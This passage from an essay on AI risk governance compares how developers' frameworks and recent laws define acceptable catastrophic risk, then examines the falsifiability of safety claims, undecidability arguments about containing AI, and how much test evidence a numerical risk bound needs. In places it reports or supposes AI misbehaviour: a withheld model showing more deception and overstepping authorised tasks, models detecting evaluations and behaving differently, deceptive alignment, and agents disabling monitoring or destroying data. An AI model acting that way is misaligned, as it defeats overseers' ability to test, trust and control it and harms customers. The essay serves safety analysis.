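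The other document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. For biological and chemical weapons, a second-tier model can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and a third-tier model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it against preset scores that suggest it may have reached the next tier, then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

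The tiers measure ability, but the decision depends on the risk that remains after safeguards. A third-tier model with excellent safeguards might be less dangerous than a second-tier model with poor ones. OpenAI says that it considers the scale and probability of harm and adds safety margins, but it publishes no scale for residual risk as it does for ability. It also describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory and has not yet published tiers for harmful manipulation. It makes a more demanding commitment to record a justification for every acceptable risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which comes close to stating in advance what would prove the claim wrong.

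Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, now in its third version, uses "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case before an external launch to show that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. Google's own governance bodies review the case. Of these developers, Google DeepMind comes closest to the practice in nuclear power and offshore oil, but in those industries a regulator reads the safety case.

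Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic scenarios, such as the spread of a known biological weapon, and Meta assesses how much a model would contribute to each. If the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, Meta stops development. If the model would help substantially without being decisive, Meta withholds it, and if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate", Meta may release it. A model that gives an attacker everything they need does not "uniquely" enable the attack if a rival's model would do the same.

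Elon Musk's company xAI is the exception in setting numerical limits. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 limits answers to restricted requests, such as those about biological weapons, to fewer than 1 in 20. It also limits dishonesty to less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Anyone with the test questions can check whether a model meets these limits, which isn't possible with a term like "acceptable". But the limits apply to a model's answers rather than to the harm that follows from them. A model that answers 4% of dangerous requests passes, yet someone who makes 25 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts are independent. Whether that answer leads to an attack depends on what it contains and who is asking.

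### Marginal risk

Several developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor behaves less carefully. Their reasoning depends on the difference between absolute risk, all the risk a system poses, and marginal risk, the risk it adds to that already posed by other systems.

Suppose that existing models create a 1 in 100 chance each year that someone uses AI to cause a catastrophe. A new model with the same weaknesses might pose a 1 in 100 risk by itself. But most people who would misuse it could already use the existing models, so its release might raise the total only from 1 in 100 to 1.1 in 100. The new model's absolute risk is 1 in 100, and its marginal risk, the amount it adds to the total, is 1 in 1,000.

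Anthropic had such a clause in a footnote to version 2.2. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic would then add little risk by comparison. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause, which requires the company to first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

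Version 3 of Anthropic's policy made marginal risk central. Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company pauses while others continue, it argues, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's absolute risk is high, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must also approve it.

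Anthropic makes some conditional promises to delay. If it has a clear lead in building a model past the automated-research threshold, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments of their own, it will delay as needed to match them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when the company would lose the most by delaying. It can still choose to stop. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that it did so in November 2026, suspending the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists the company's steps as voluntary.

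The main objection to marginal-risk clauses is that they let the limit drift upward. In the example above, ten developers could each release a model that adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly risk, and each could truthfully call its contribution small. Together they would double the risk from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, without anyone having decided that 2 in 100 was acceptable. The next developer would then measure its contribution against the higher total.

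A fixed point of comparison limits this drift. In version 2.2, Anthropic measured help with weapons against the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. With a fixed baseline, a model doesn't look safer when a rival releases something dangerous. However, the companies use these baselines only to decide whether a model counts as capable. A marginal-risk clause applies later, when a company decides how much of the resulting risk to accept.

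Critics also object that the promise changed. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the original policy read as an unconditional commitment, and that if it depended on competitors, Anthropic could have said so from the start. GovAI answers that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

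Marginal risk is the right measure for a company judging what its own pause would achieve, but it is a poor guide for everyone else, because people are exposed to the total risk. Anthropic's promise to report absolute risk even when its marginal contribution is small therefore seems essential. Reporting it would at least make a gradual rise in risk visible, although it would not stop the rise.

### The EU Code of Practice

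The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers them a way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary. Its chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Commitment 4 covers the decision whether each risk is acceptable, and in outline it works like this:

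1. **Set the tiers.** Under Measure 4.1, the developer defines measurable risk tiers for each risk, based on what models can do. It may add estimates of the risk itself. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. For risks outside the four named ones, it may use other criteria if tiers don't suit.
2. **State and justify the rule.** The developer describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must also justify why following that rule keeps the risk acceptable.
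3. **Add a safety margin.** The margin must allow for improvements in the model after testing, for tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and for safeguards that people get around.
4. **Decide.** Under Measure 4.2, the developer proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or can foresee that it soon won't, it must act before going further, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. It then repeats the assessment.

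The Code sets out a procedure for producing an acceptance criterion. It is better than the procedures most developers had adopted by themselves, because it requires them to set the rule in advance and include a margin for error. A developer could use it to make a bounded-risk claim, for example by starting a tier at a 1 in 100,000 yearly probability of a stated attack. But the Code doesn't require a probability, and OpenAI's tiers, which are defined in words, show how a company can follow the same steps without one.

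Step 2 requires a developer to show that its rule keeps risk acceptable, but the Code has no independent definition of "acceptable". The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, then sends its framework and a report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 and can request information, evaluate models and impose fines. It can therefore challenge a weak justification, and its decisions may gradually define the term.

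### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a large-scale harm in one of several listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess such risks, which thresholds they use and how they decide whether their safeguards are adequate. It specifies how large the harm must be to count as catastrophic, but not how probable it must be before a developer has to stop.

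SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. A developer therefore can't use that exclusion by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions.

The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. It also bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

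The ban creates more legal risk for some safety claims than for others. Company records would probably show whether the claim "We test every model for help with biological weapons before release" is true. "The risk is very low" is harder to prove false, and the attorney general would have to show that no reasonable company could have believed it. A claim that the risk is less than 1 in 100,000 falls between the two, since a regulator could at least examine the calculation. Developers that make precise claims may therefore be easier to prosecute than those that use vague adjectives, which is an unintended effect of the law. A company can also reduce its chance of violating its own framework by promising little in it.

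New York came closer to setting a real limit. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Like the standard for cars, this one didn't put a number on acceptable risk, but a court could have ruled on it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The final version, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also creates a state office to oversee these developers.

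The size of the harm varies more between these instruments than the form of the promise:

| Instrument | Harm covered | Limit on the risk | Who decides whether it is met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The most severe, such as threats to human existence | A "strong argument"; no figure | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and trust |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Sufficiently minimize" | OpenAI's leadership |
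| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | "Acceptable levels", with margins | OpenAI, with advice from its safety group |
| Google DeepMind | Severe harm linked to critical capabilities | A manageable level | Google's governance bodies |
| Meta, 2025 | Listed catastrophic scenarios | "Moderate" | Meta |
| xAI, 2025 | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Scores on tests, such as under 1 answer in 20 | xAI |
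| EU Code | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | The developer's own criteria, with a margin | The developer, under the Commission's supervision |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | None; the developer must follow its framework | The developer; the attorney general enforces |

An accident that killed 60 people would count as catastrophic under California law, but could be well below the level of harm that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's policy addresses. Two companies that say catastrophic risk is low may therefore be referring to very different events.

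### A release that failed the test

Promises that a company defines and judges for itself can still affect what it does. On September 28, 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Journal*, the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

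The decision must have been expensive, with competitors releasing new models every few months. It is good evidence that OpenAI took its standard seriously, and that a criterion can stop a release without any estimate of how many people the model might harm. Because the standard concerned behaviour in tests, OpenAI only had to show that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to behave well enough, which is much easier to establish before release than that it would probably cause a catastrophe.

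OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The later model may have behaved better, or the standard may have changed. To rule out a change in the standard, an outsider would need the pass marks from September and November and both models' scores.

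## Which safety claims evidence can refute

A test can stop a release only if some result counts as failing it. Similarly, evidence can refute a safety claim only if some possible observation would show the claim to be wrong. Claims that meet this condition are called falsifiable, a term that comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper wanted a clear criterion for telling scientific theories from metaphysical or mythological claims.

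### Popper's asymmetry

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper pointed out that observations can contradict a general statement but can never prove it. "This coding agent never destroys a customer's data" is such a statement. A million runs without data loss don't prove it, because the next run could wipe a customer's database, and a single wiped database would refute it.

Even so, people can dispute whether an accident counts. The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without it. Kasirzadeh (2024) objected in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that a model could contribute indirectly, or that several models could cause a disaster together although each was below the danger threshold. Thousands of people could then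 die in a disaster to which AI contributed, and every developer could still truthfully claim that its model had caused no catastrophe.

A company can also defend an absolute claim after an accident by adding conditions. It might say that the customer had switched off a safeguard, or that the task was outside the intended use. Popper objected to such changes when people made them only to save a theory. A company can avoid this problem by writing down the conditions before anyone uses the system.

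In one respect, safety claims are easier to refute than scientific theories. Popper wanted refutations that other scientists could reproduce, but if the logs show that an agent wiped a database, the claim that it never would is false even if nobody can make it happen again. The refutation may not be very informative, though, because it would be just as decisive for an agent that wipes one database in ten billion runs as for one that wipes a database every day.

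Popper also held that passing tests never makes a theory more probable. Few engineers could work on that basis, because they need test results to help them decide whether to use a system. A million clean runs that resemble real use are strong evidence that the agent rarely destroys data, although they don't prove that it never will. Much of the case for bounded-risk claims is that tests can support a bound on risk even when they can't establish an absence of harm.

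### Claims about probability

If a company says a risk is acceptable but gives no number, the claim is hard to refute, because the company can always reply that it expected some losses. A large enough disaster would discredit the claim, but nobody can say beforehand how large it would have to be.

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) separate descriptive claims from claims that a model is safe enough. One of their examples of a descriptive claim is that a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a public test. Another laboratory could run the test and get 70%. But a developer that had concluded from the 94% that its model was safe enough could accept the new figure and keep its conclusion by arguing that other safeguards make up the difference. Setting a required refusal rate as an acceptance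 criterion would prevent this.

A limit on the probability of harm per use is much easier to test. Suppose a company claims that its agent destroys data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. Strictly, no result contradicts this, since even 1,000 losses in 50,000 tasks could be bad luck. Popper recognised this problem and proposed that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as ruled out. The company could, for example, promise to withdraw its claim if it finds ten or more losses in 50,000 test tasks. If the true rate were exactly at the limit and the tasks were independent, the company would expect five losses and would find ten or more about 3% of the time. If the true rate were four times the limit, it would find ten or more over 99% of the time, though testing a stricter limit this reliably would take more tasks.

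This method fails for a catastrophe that could happen only once. Suppose someone claims that the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people is below 1 in 10 million. Even if the true probability were 1 in 1,000, ten thousand times the limit, a decade would have a 99% chance of passing without the accident, so waiting provides almost no evidence about the claim. The accident would be strong evidence against it, but only after 1,000 people had died. Someone who had been 99.9% sure that the probability was 1 in 10 million, and had given the remaining 0.1% to the possibility that it was 1 in 100, should be only about 1% sure of the lower figure after the accident.

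Engineers deal with this by breaking the claim into parts they can test. Suppose the worst outcome for a company is that a coding agent permanently destroys its main database. For that to happen, the agent must send an unauthorised delete command, a human reviewer must approve it, and the backups must fail. If the yearly probability of such a command is 1 in 1,000, the reviewer approves 1 in 50 of them, and the backups fail 1 time in 100, the yearly probability of losing the database is 1 in 5 million. The company can run the agent on many realistic tasks, slip delete commands into the reviewer's queue, and practise restoring the backups. Each test could refute one of the three figures without anyone losing data.

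Multiplying the figures also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the agent's password also opens the backups, an agent that deletes the database may well delete them too. The backups would then offer almost no protection, and the true risk would be close to 1 in 50,000, a hundred times higher than estimated, even though all three tests gave correct results. The company could discover this by running the agent on a complete copy of the system, including the backups. Some figures in a risk estimate can't be tested at all. Anthropic's estimate of biological risk, for example, includes how many people will try to build a biological weapon next year, which no laboratory can measure.

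### Five forms of claim

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and classifies the claims that safety cases make. In its classification, an "absolute" claim is that a system is acceptably safe, not that it is harmless. The paper treats "threshold-based" mainly as a kind of argument, but a claim can also be threshold-based. The examples below follow the paper's, and the last column gives an observation that would refute each one.

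| Form | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved workplaces | Nothing definite, until someone defines "acceptably" |
| Marginal | The system is at least as safe as the previous version on relevant misuse tests | A clearly worse result than the previous version's on one of those tests |
| Threshold-based | The rate of harmful errors is below a stated limit | More harmful errors than chance could plausibly produce at that limit |
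| Capability-limited, by outside controls | The system cannot connect to the internet | One connection |
| Capability-limited, by the model's own nature | The model cannot work out information beyond its approved sources | One correct answer that it could not have taken from those sources |
| Conditional on use | The system is safe when authorised staff give it text from internal sources | Unacceptable harm while staff meet all the conditions; harm at other times doesn't count |
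| Conditional, with a shutdown | The system is safe within its tested range and stops safely when it leaves that range | One departure from the range after which it carries on |

The safety claims that are easiest to refute tend to rule out the least harm. A single connection would disprove "The system cannot connect to the internet", but a system without internet access can still give a doctor a dangerously wrong summary.

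A marginal claim, that one system is no worse than another, depends on how safe the other system is. Lee and colleagues found that studies often made such claims without stating this baseline. Their own case study shows how hard a marginal claim can be to refute. It covers a government pilot in which AI replaces one of two people who score bids for contracts, and they claim that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 invented bids, the AI and a human were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans.

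The case study sets a tolerance of 5%. If this means five percentage points above the human figure, inconsistency could rise from 3% to nearly 8% without failing the test. If it means 5% in total, inconsistency could still rise by two-thirds. Either way, a process clearly worse than the old one could pass, contrary to the claim. The researchers used consistency as a substitute for safety because there are no definitively correct scores, but two reviewers can agree on the wrong supplier.

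Evidence may also undermine the argument for a claim without refuting the claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) identifies four doubtful assumptions in a Google DeepMind safety case. One is that people's ability to act stealthily in test scenarios is equivalent to an AI system's ability to do so in real use. If an experiment showed that the two differ greatly, the safety case would lose much of its support, but the model might still be unable to cause the harm in question. The developer should then withdraw the claim until it has a better argument.

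Finally, evidence can refute a safety claim only if someone is able to examine it. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce, because developers withhold the prompts, scoring rules and methods. Their example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk report and evaluations by outside groups. They consider this the most cooperative kind of disclosure currently available, but key parts of the risk report remained redacted and outsiders could not repeat the tests behind the main safety claims.

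They propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, require authors to publish this material or, if it is dangerous, show it to confidential reviewers. Authors who could do neither could still describe their results, but could not use them to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. This rule seems sensible, and it doesn't force anyone to publish instructions for a weapon. But it would apply only to papers submitted to the conference, and companies make most of their claims about releases in their own reports.

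### The argument from computability

Proof might seem to offer a way round Popper's asymmetry. If a computer could examine any program and determine whether it would do harm, a developer could establish an absence of harm without testing every case. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, showed that no such general procedure can exist. They relied on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Their proof works by contradiction:

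1. Suppose there is a perfect checker. Given any program and its input, it always gives a correct answer, in a finite time, to the question of whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program and input, and call them T and I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and does something harmful if T ever stops.
3. The new program does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs forever.
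4. The checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether T stops. Since this works for every T and I, the checker would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable. So there is no perfect checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, could run any program. They conclude that nobody could guarantee that it would stay contained.

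The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must handle every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, compares this with mathematics. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and researchers have proved that the core of an operating system correctly implements its specification.

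One of the 2021 paper's examples, the "busy beaver", has since illustrated the point. A busy beaver is the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size, and in 2021 about 40 machines with five internal states remained unresolved. But in 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

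A checker can also avoid Turing's problem by sometimes returning "unknown". If engineers approve only programs that the checker proves harmless, they will reject some harmless ones, but they won't approve a harmful one. They then have to build systems simple enough to pass.

Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this would help with a superintelligence, because it would need to use general-purpose programming languages and take the state of the world as input. CSER replies that engineers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs. That doesn't suit a coding agent, which exists to write and run new programs, but engineers can still prove properties of the software around the agent.

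*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to do this. A filter checks each output against a formal rule and replaces any forbidden output with a permitted one. If the coding agent's commands can reach a database only through a filter that blocks every delete command, the company can prove that no delete command will get through. That proof justifies an absence claim, which a million test runs could not have done.

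It is still not a claim that the data are safe, because the agent could overwrite every record with blanks, which the filter permits. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the rule is the main practical difficulty. They also warn that a guarantee about single outputs may fail when a model runs in a loop, as agents do. For example, the coding agent might turn off backups and then fill the database with errors. Each command could pass the filter even though the sequence destroys the data. They propose forcing the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. This makes it possible in principle to check every sequence, but the check could take impractically long.

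Proof can therefore show that a system lacks a precisely defined behaviour, but whether that behaviour covers the harm people care about is an empirical question. For cases where proof is impossible, Alfonseca and colleagues allow approximate methods with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", which means accepting a bounded risk.

### Evidence of absence

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls alignment an "evidence-of-absence problem". While most AI researchers try to show what a system can do, alignment researchers have to justify, with very high confidence, that a system will not fail in an unacceptable way, even when someone is trying to make it fail. Following Popper and the philosopher Deborah Mayo, Navaie treats a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe tests. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it.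 Giving a coding agent full permissions, confusing instructions and a realistic copy of a customer's system is closer to a severe test than asking it to tidy an obviously fake database.

A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them makes severe testing harder. Navaie goes further, writing that an apparent pass "may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. If passing and failing both counted as evidence of danger, no test could refute the suspicion that a model is dangerous, just as no test can refute a vague claim that it is safe. Cormac Herley has raised this problem about claims that a computer is insecure.

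Under probability theory, passing and failing the same test can't both be evidence that a model is deceptive. If failing makes deception more likely, passing must make it less likely, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and that honest models always pass. If deceptive models pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.5%. If they pass half the time, it lowers the chance to about 5%. So passing a weak test is real but poor evidence of safety.

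Navaie also ran a pilot study of ten alignment papers to examine how often researchers have their claims checked. None of the papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to refute its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and one met the standard for sharing its materials.

The pilot covered only ten papers, so the 95% confidence interval for independent verification runs from 0% to 27.8%, and the true rate could be one paper in four. The interval also does not account for classification errors, and Navaie classified the papers alone. A full study of at least 30 papers, with a second person classifying them, is under way. Other teams usually replicate a result after its publication, so a paper can seldom cite its own replication. A low figure might therefore be normal in any field,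 and the pilot has no comparison group to check this. The pilot does suggest that authors rarely arrange an outside check before they publish.

A separate audit of eight influential papers adds a little evidence. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers. But on a scale from 0 to 2, the reported averages were 0 for papers on testing by attack, 0.75 for papers on learning from human preferences, and 1 for the two remaining groups. A score of 1 means strong internal checks with no outside verification, so the audit is better evidence of a shortage of outside checks than of a shortage of checks overall. A second person scored only three of the eight papers.

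The paper is ambiguous about whether safety requires an absence of harm or a bound on risk. It describes the field's mission as ensuring that catastrophic failures "never occur", but it also says researchers should bound the probability and size of the worst outcomes and quantify the risk that remains. It would treat any catastrophic risk above zero as unacceptable until researchers have exhaustively analysed and reduced it, which implies that a risk can become acceptable without reaching zero. In practice, the standard is therefore a bound on risk, though the paper doesn't give a number for it.

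Navaie cites aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but only as an analogy. The paper leaves out such a number for AI because researchers lack long accident records, stable systems and a complete list of ways their systems can fail, and because no finite set of tests can cover everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do. Navaie therefore asks for claims that outsiders can inspect and challenge, with stronger evidence where the possible harm is worse, and doesn't offer to certify that any system is safe.

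Such a standard can show that a developer's evidence is poor, but not that the risk is too high. Its most useful requirement may be that researchers who make a claim about the remaining risk name "plausible falsifiers", observations that would show the claim to be wrong. A company that rates a risk "very low" could meet this requirement without calculating a probability, for example by stating that it would withdraw the rating if a model disabled its own monitoring even once in internal use.

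## How much evidence a numerical bound needs

A company that puts a number on its risk needs enough evidence to support the number. The simplest evidence is a run of trials without a failure, and a short calculation gives the number of trials needed.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a trial ends in failure. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. A claim at 95% confidence needs so many clean trials that a system exactly at the limit would get through them only 5% of the time:

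(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is almost exactly −p, so the company needs about 3/p clean trials. Equivalently, n clean trials support a bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Limit | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
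| 1 in 20,000 | 59,900 | 92,100 |
| 1 in 40,000 | 119,800 | 184,200 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |

Moving from 95% to 99% confidence takes about half as many trials again, whereas halving the limit doubles the number.

Systems that are safer than the limit often fail this test. If the limit is 1 in 20,000, an agent with a true failure probability of 1 in 40,000 is twice as safe as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 59,900 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need to be about 28 times safer than required. The company can plan a test that allows one failure, but that test needs about 94,900 trials.

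If the agent fails in trial 50,000, the company may want to fix the fault and restart the count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep both the failure and the successes in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing.

The company also has to decide what counts as a trial. The claim about the coding agent limits the probability of data loss in a year of one customer's work, so a trial is a customer-year (one customer's work for a year), not a single task. If each customer runs 20,000 tasks a year, 59,900 customer-years contain about 1.2 billion tasks. At $1 to run and check each task, the test would cost about $1.2 billion. A company that ran only 59,900 tasks and announced a limit of 1 in 20,000 per year would overstate its evidence by a factor of 20,000.

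### How AI testing breaks the assumptions

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent, the test tasks resemble real use, and somebody notices every failure.

Trials of an AI model are often less independent than they look. A company might reach 59,900 trials by writing 600 tasks and running each about 100 times. If the agent's failures depend mostly on the task, the company effectively has only 600 trials, which support a bound of 1 in 200. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that claims which assume independence can become too optimistic as clean runs accumulate. But *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes prior beliefs under which a cautious assessor who doubts independence ends up nearly as confident as one who assumes it. Assessors have to state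 their own prior beliefs to know which result applies.

Making tests resemble real use is harder. Customers give a general-purpose agent tasks that nobody at the company thought of, and attackers change their methods when old ones stop working. Software engineers had already met a milder version of this problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, pointed out that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

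Older software at least behaved the same way whether or not anyone was testing it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. If an agent recognises 90% of its tests and takes special care in them, only about 5,990 of the 59,900 clean trials are evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. The bound weakens from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000. If it recognises every test, no number of clean trials supports any bound on what it does elsewhere. The company usually doesn't know what percentage of tests the agent recognises, so it can't simply correct for this.

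Finally, a failure that nobody notices counts as a success. An agent might corrupt a few records that the customer doesn't open for months, and if another AI model checks the results, it may overlook the same errors. Even a small chance that the check is broken limits how much repeated runs can prove. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be perfect or so bad that a working check would certainly catch it, and there is a 1% chance that the check catches nothing. After a million clean runs, the probability that the agent is bad is still about 1%, because a broken check would have passed it every time. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) examines this effect in archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography. It finds that even surprisingly low rates of systemic failure make high confidence very difficult to achieve, and that a long unanimous run can eventually reduce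 confidence by suggesting that something is wrong with the test.

### The limits of testing in aviation and driving

Engineers ran into the limits of this method long before anyone applied it to AI. Littlewood and Strigini thought aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours was reasonable, because it corresponds to roughly a 10% chance that one such system fails catastrophically in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But they were concerned that nobody could show by testing that complex software met the target.

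An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for a time without failure should give it a 50% chance of running for the same time again. To give it a 50% chance of running for another billion hours, the observer would need to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. If someone tests a program for only 1,000 hours and then claims it will typically run for a million, nearly all of their confidence comes from beliefs they held before the test.

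Fixing faults during testing yields diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. In one command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, but this took a nearly twelvefold increase in total test time, from 6,380 to 74,364 units. A good record in earlier projects doesn't provide enough evidence either. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the chance that it fails next time is still 1 in 12.

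Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked how long a test would take if the software had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing a single copy should expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they test 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, which is that engineers could test for failure rates this low if the system receives inputs rarely but can process test inputs very quickly.

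AI developers can gather test evidence faster than aircraft makers because they can run many thousands of copies of a model at once, so money limits them more than time does. But copies that all work in the same simulated office produce much of the same evidence, and checking whether each result was correct can take longer than producing it.

When the realistic test of a system is the real world, gathering enough evidence for a numerical bound can take years, as it would for driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion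 miles, or 400 years.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years, and by the same arithmetic 275 million would take about five months. This is a fair objection to the timescale, but testing with such a fleet would expose the public to the risk being measured. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, about three people would die in those 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot establish how safe the cars are, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they go on sale, and that some uncertainty will remain even with better methods.

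### What a confidence level guarantees

A bound without a confidence level is incomplete, because the reader needs to know how likely it is to be wrong and what could happen if it is. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out the worst case. An expert is sure to degree 1 − y that a system's probability of failure is below x, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic reading is that the system fails with probability x if the expert is right, and fails every time if the expert is wrong. The probability that it fails on its next use is then

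(1 − y)x + y = x + y − xy.

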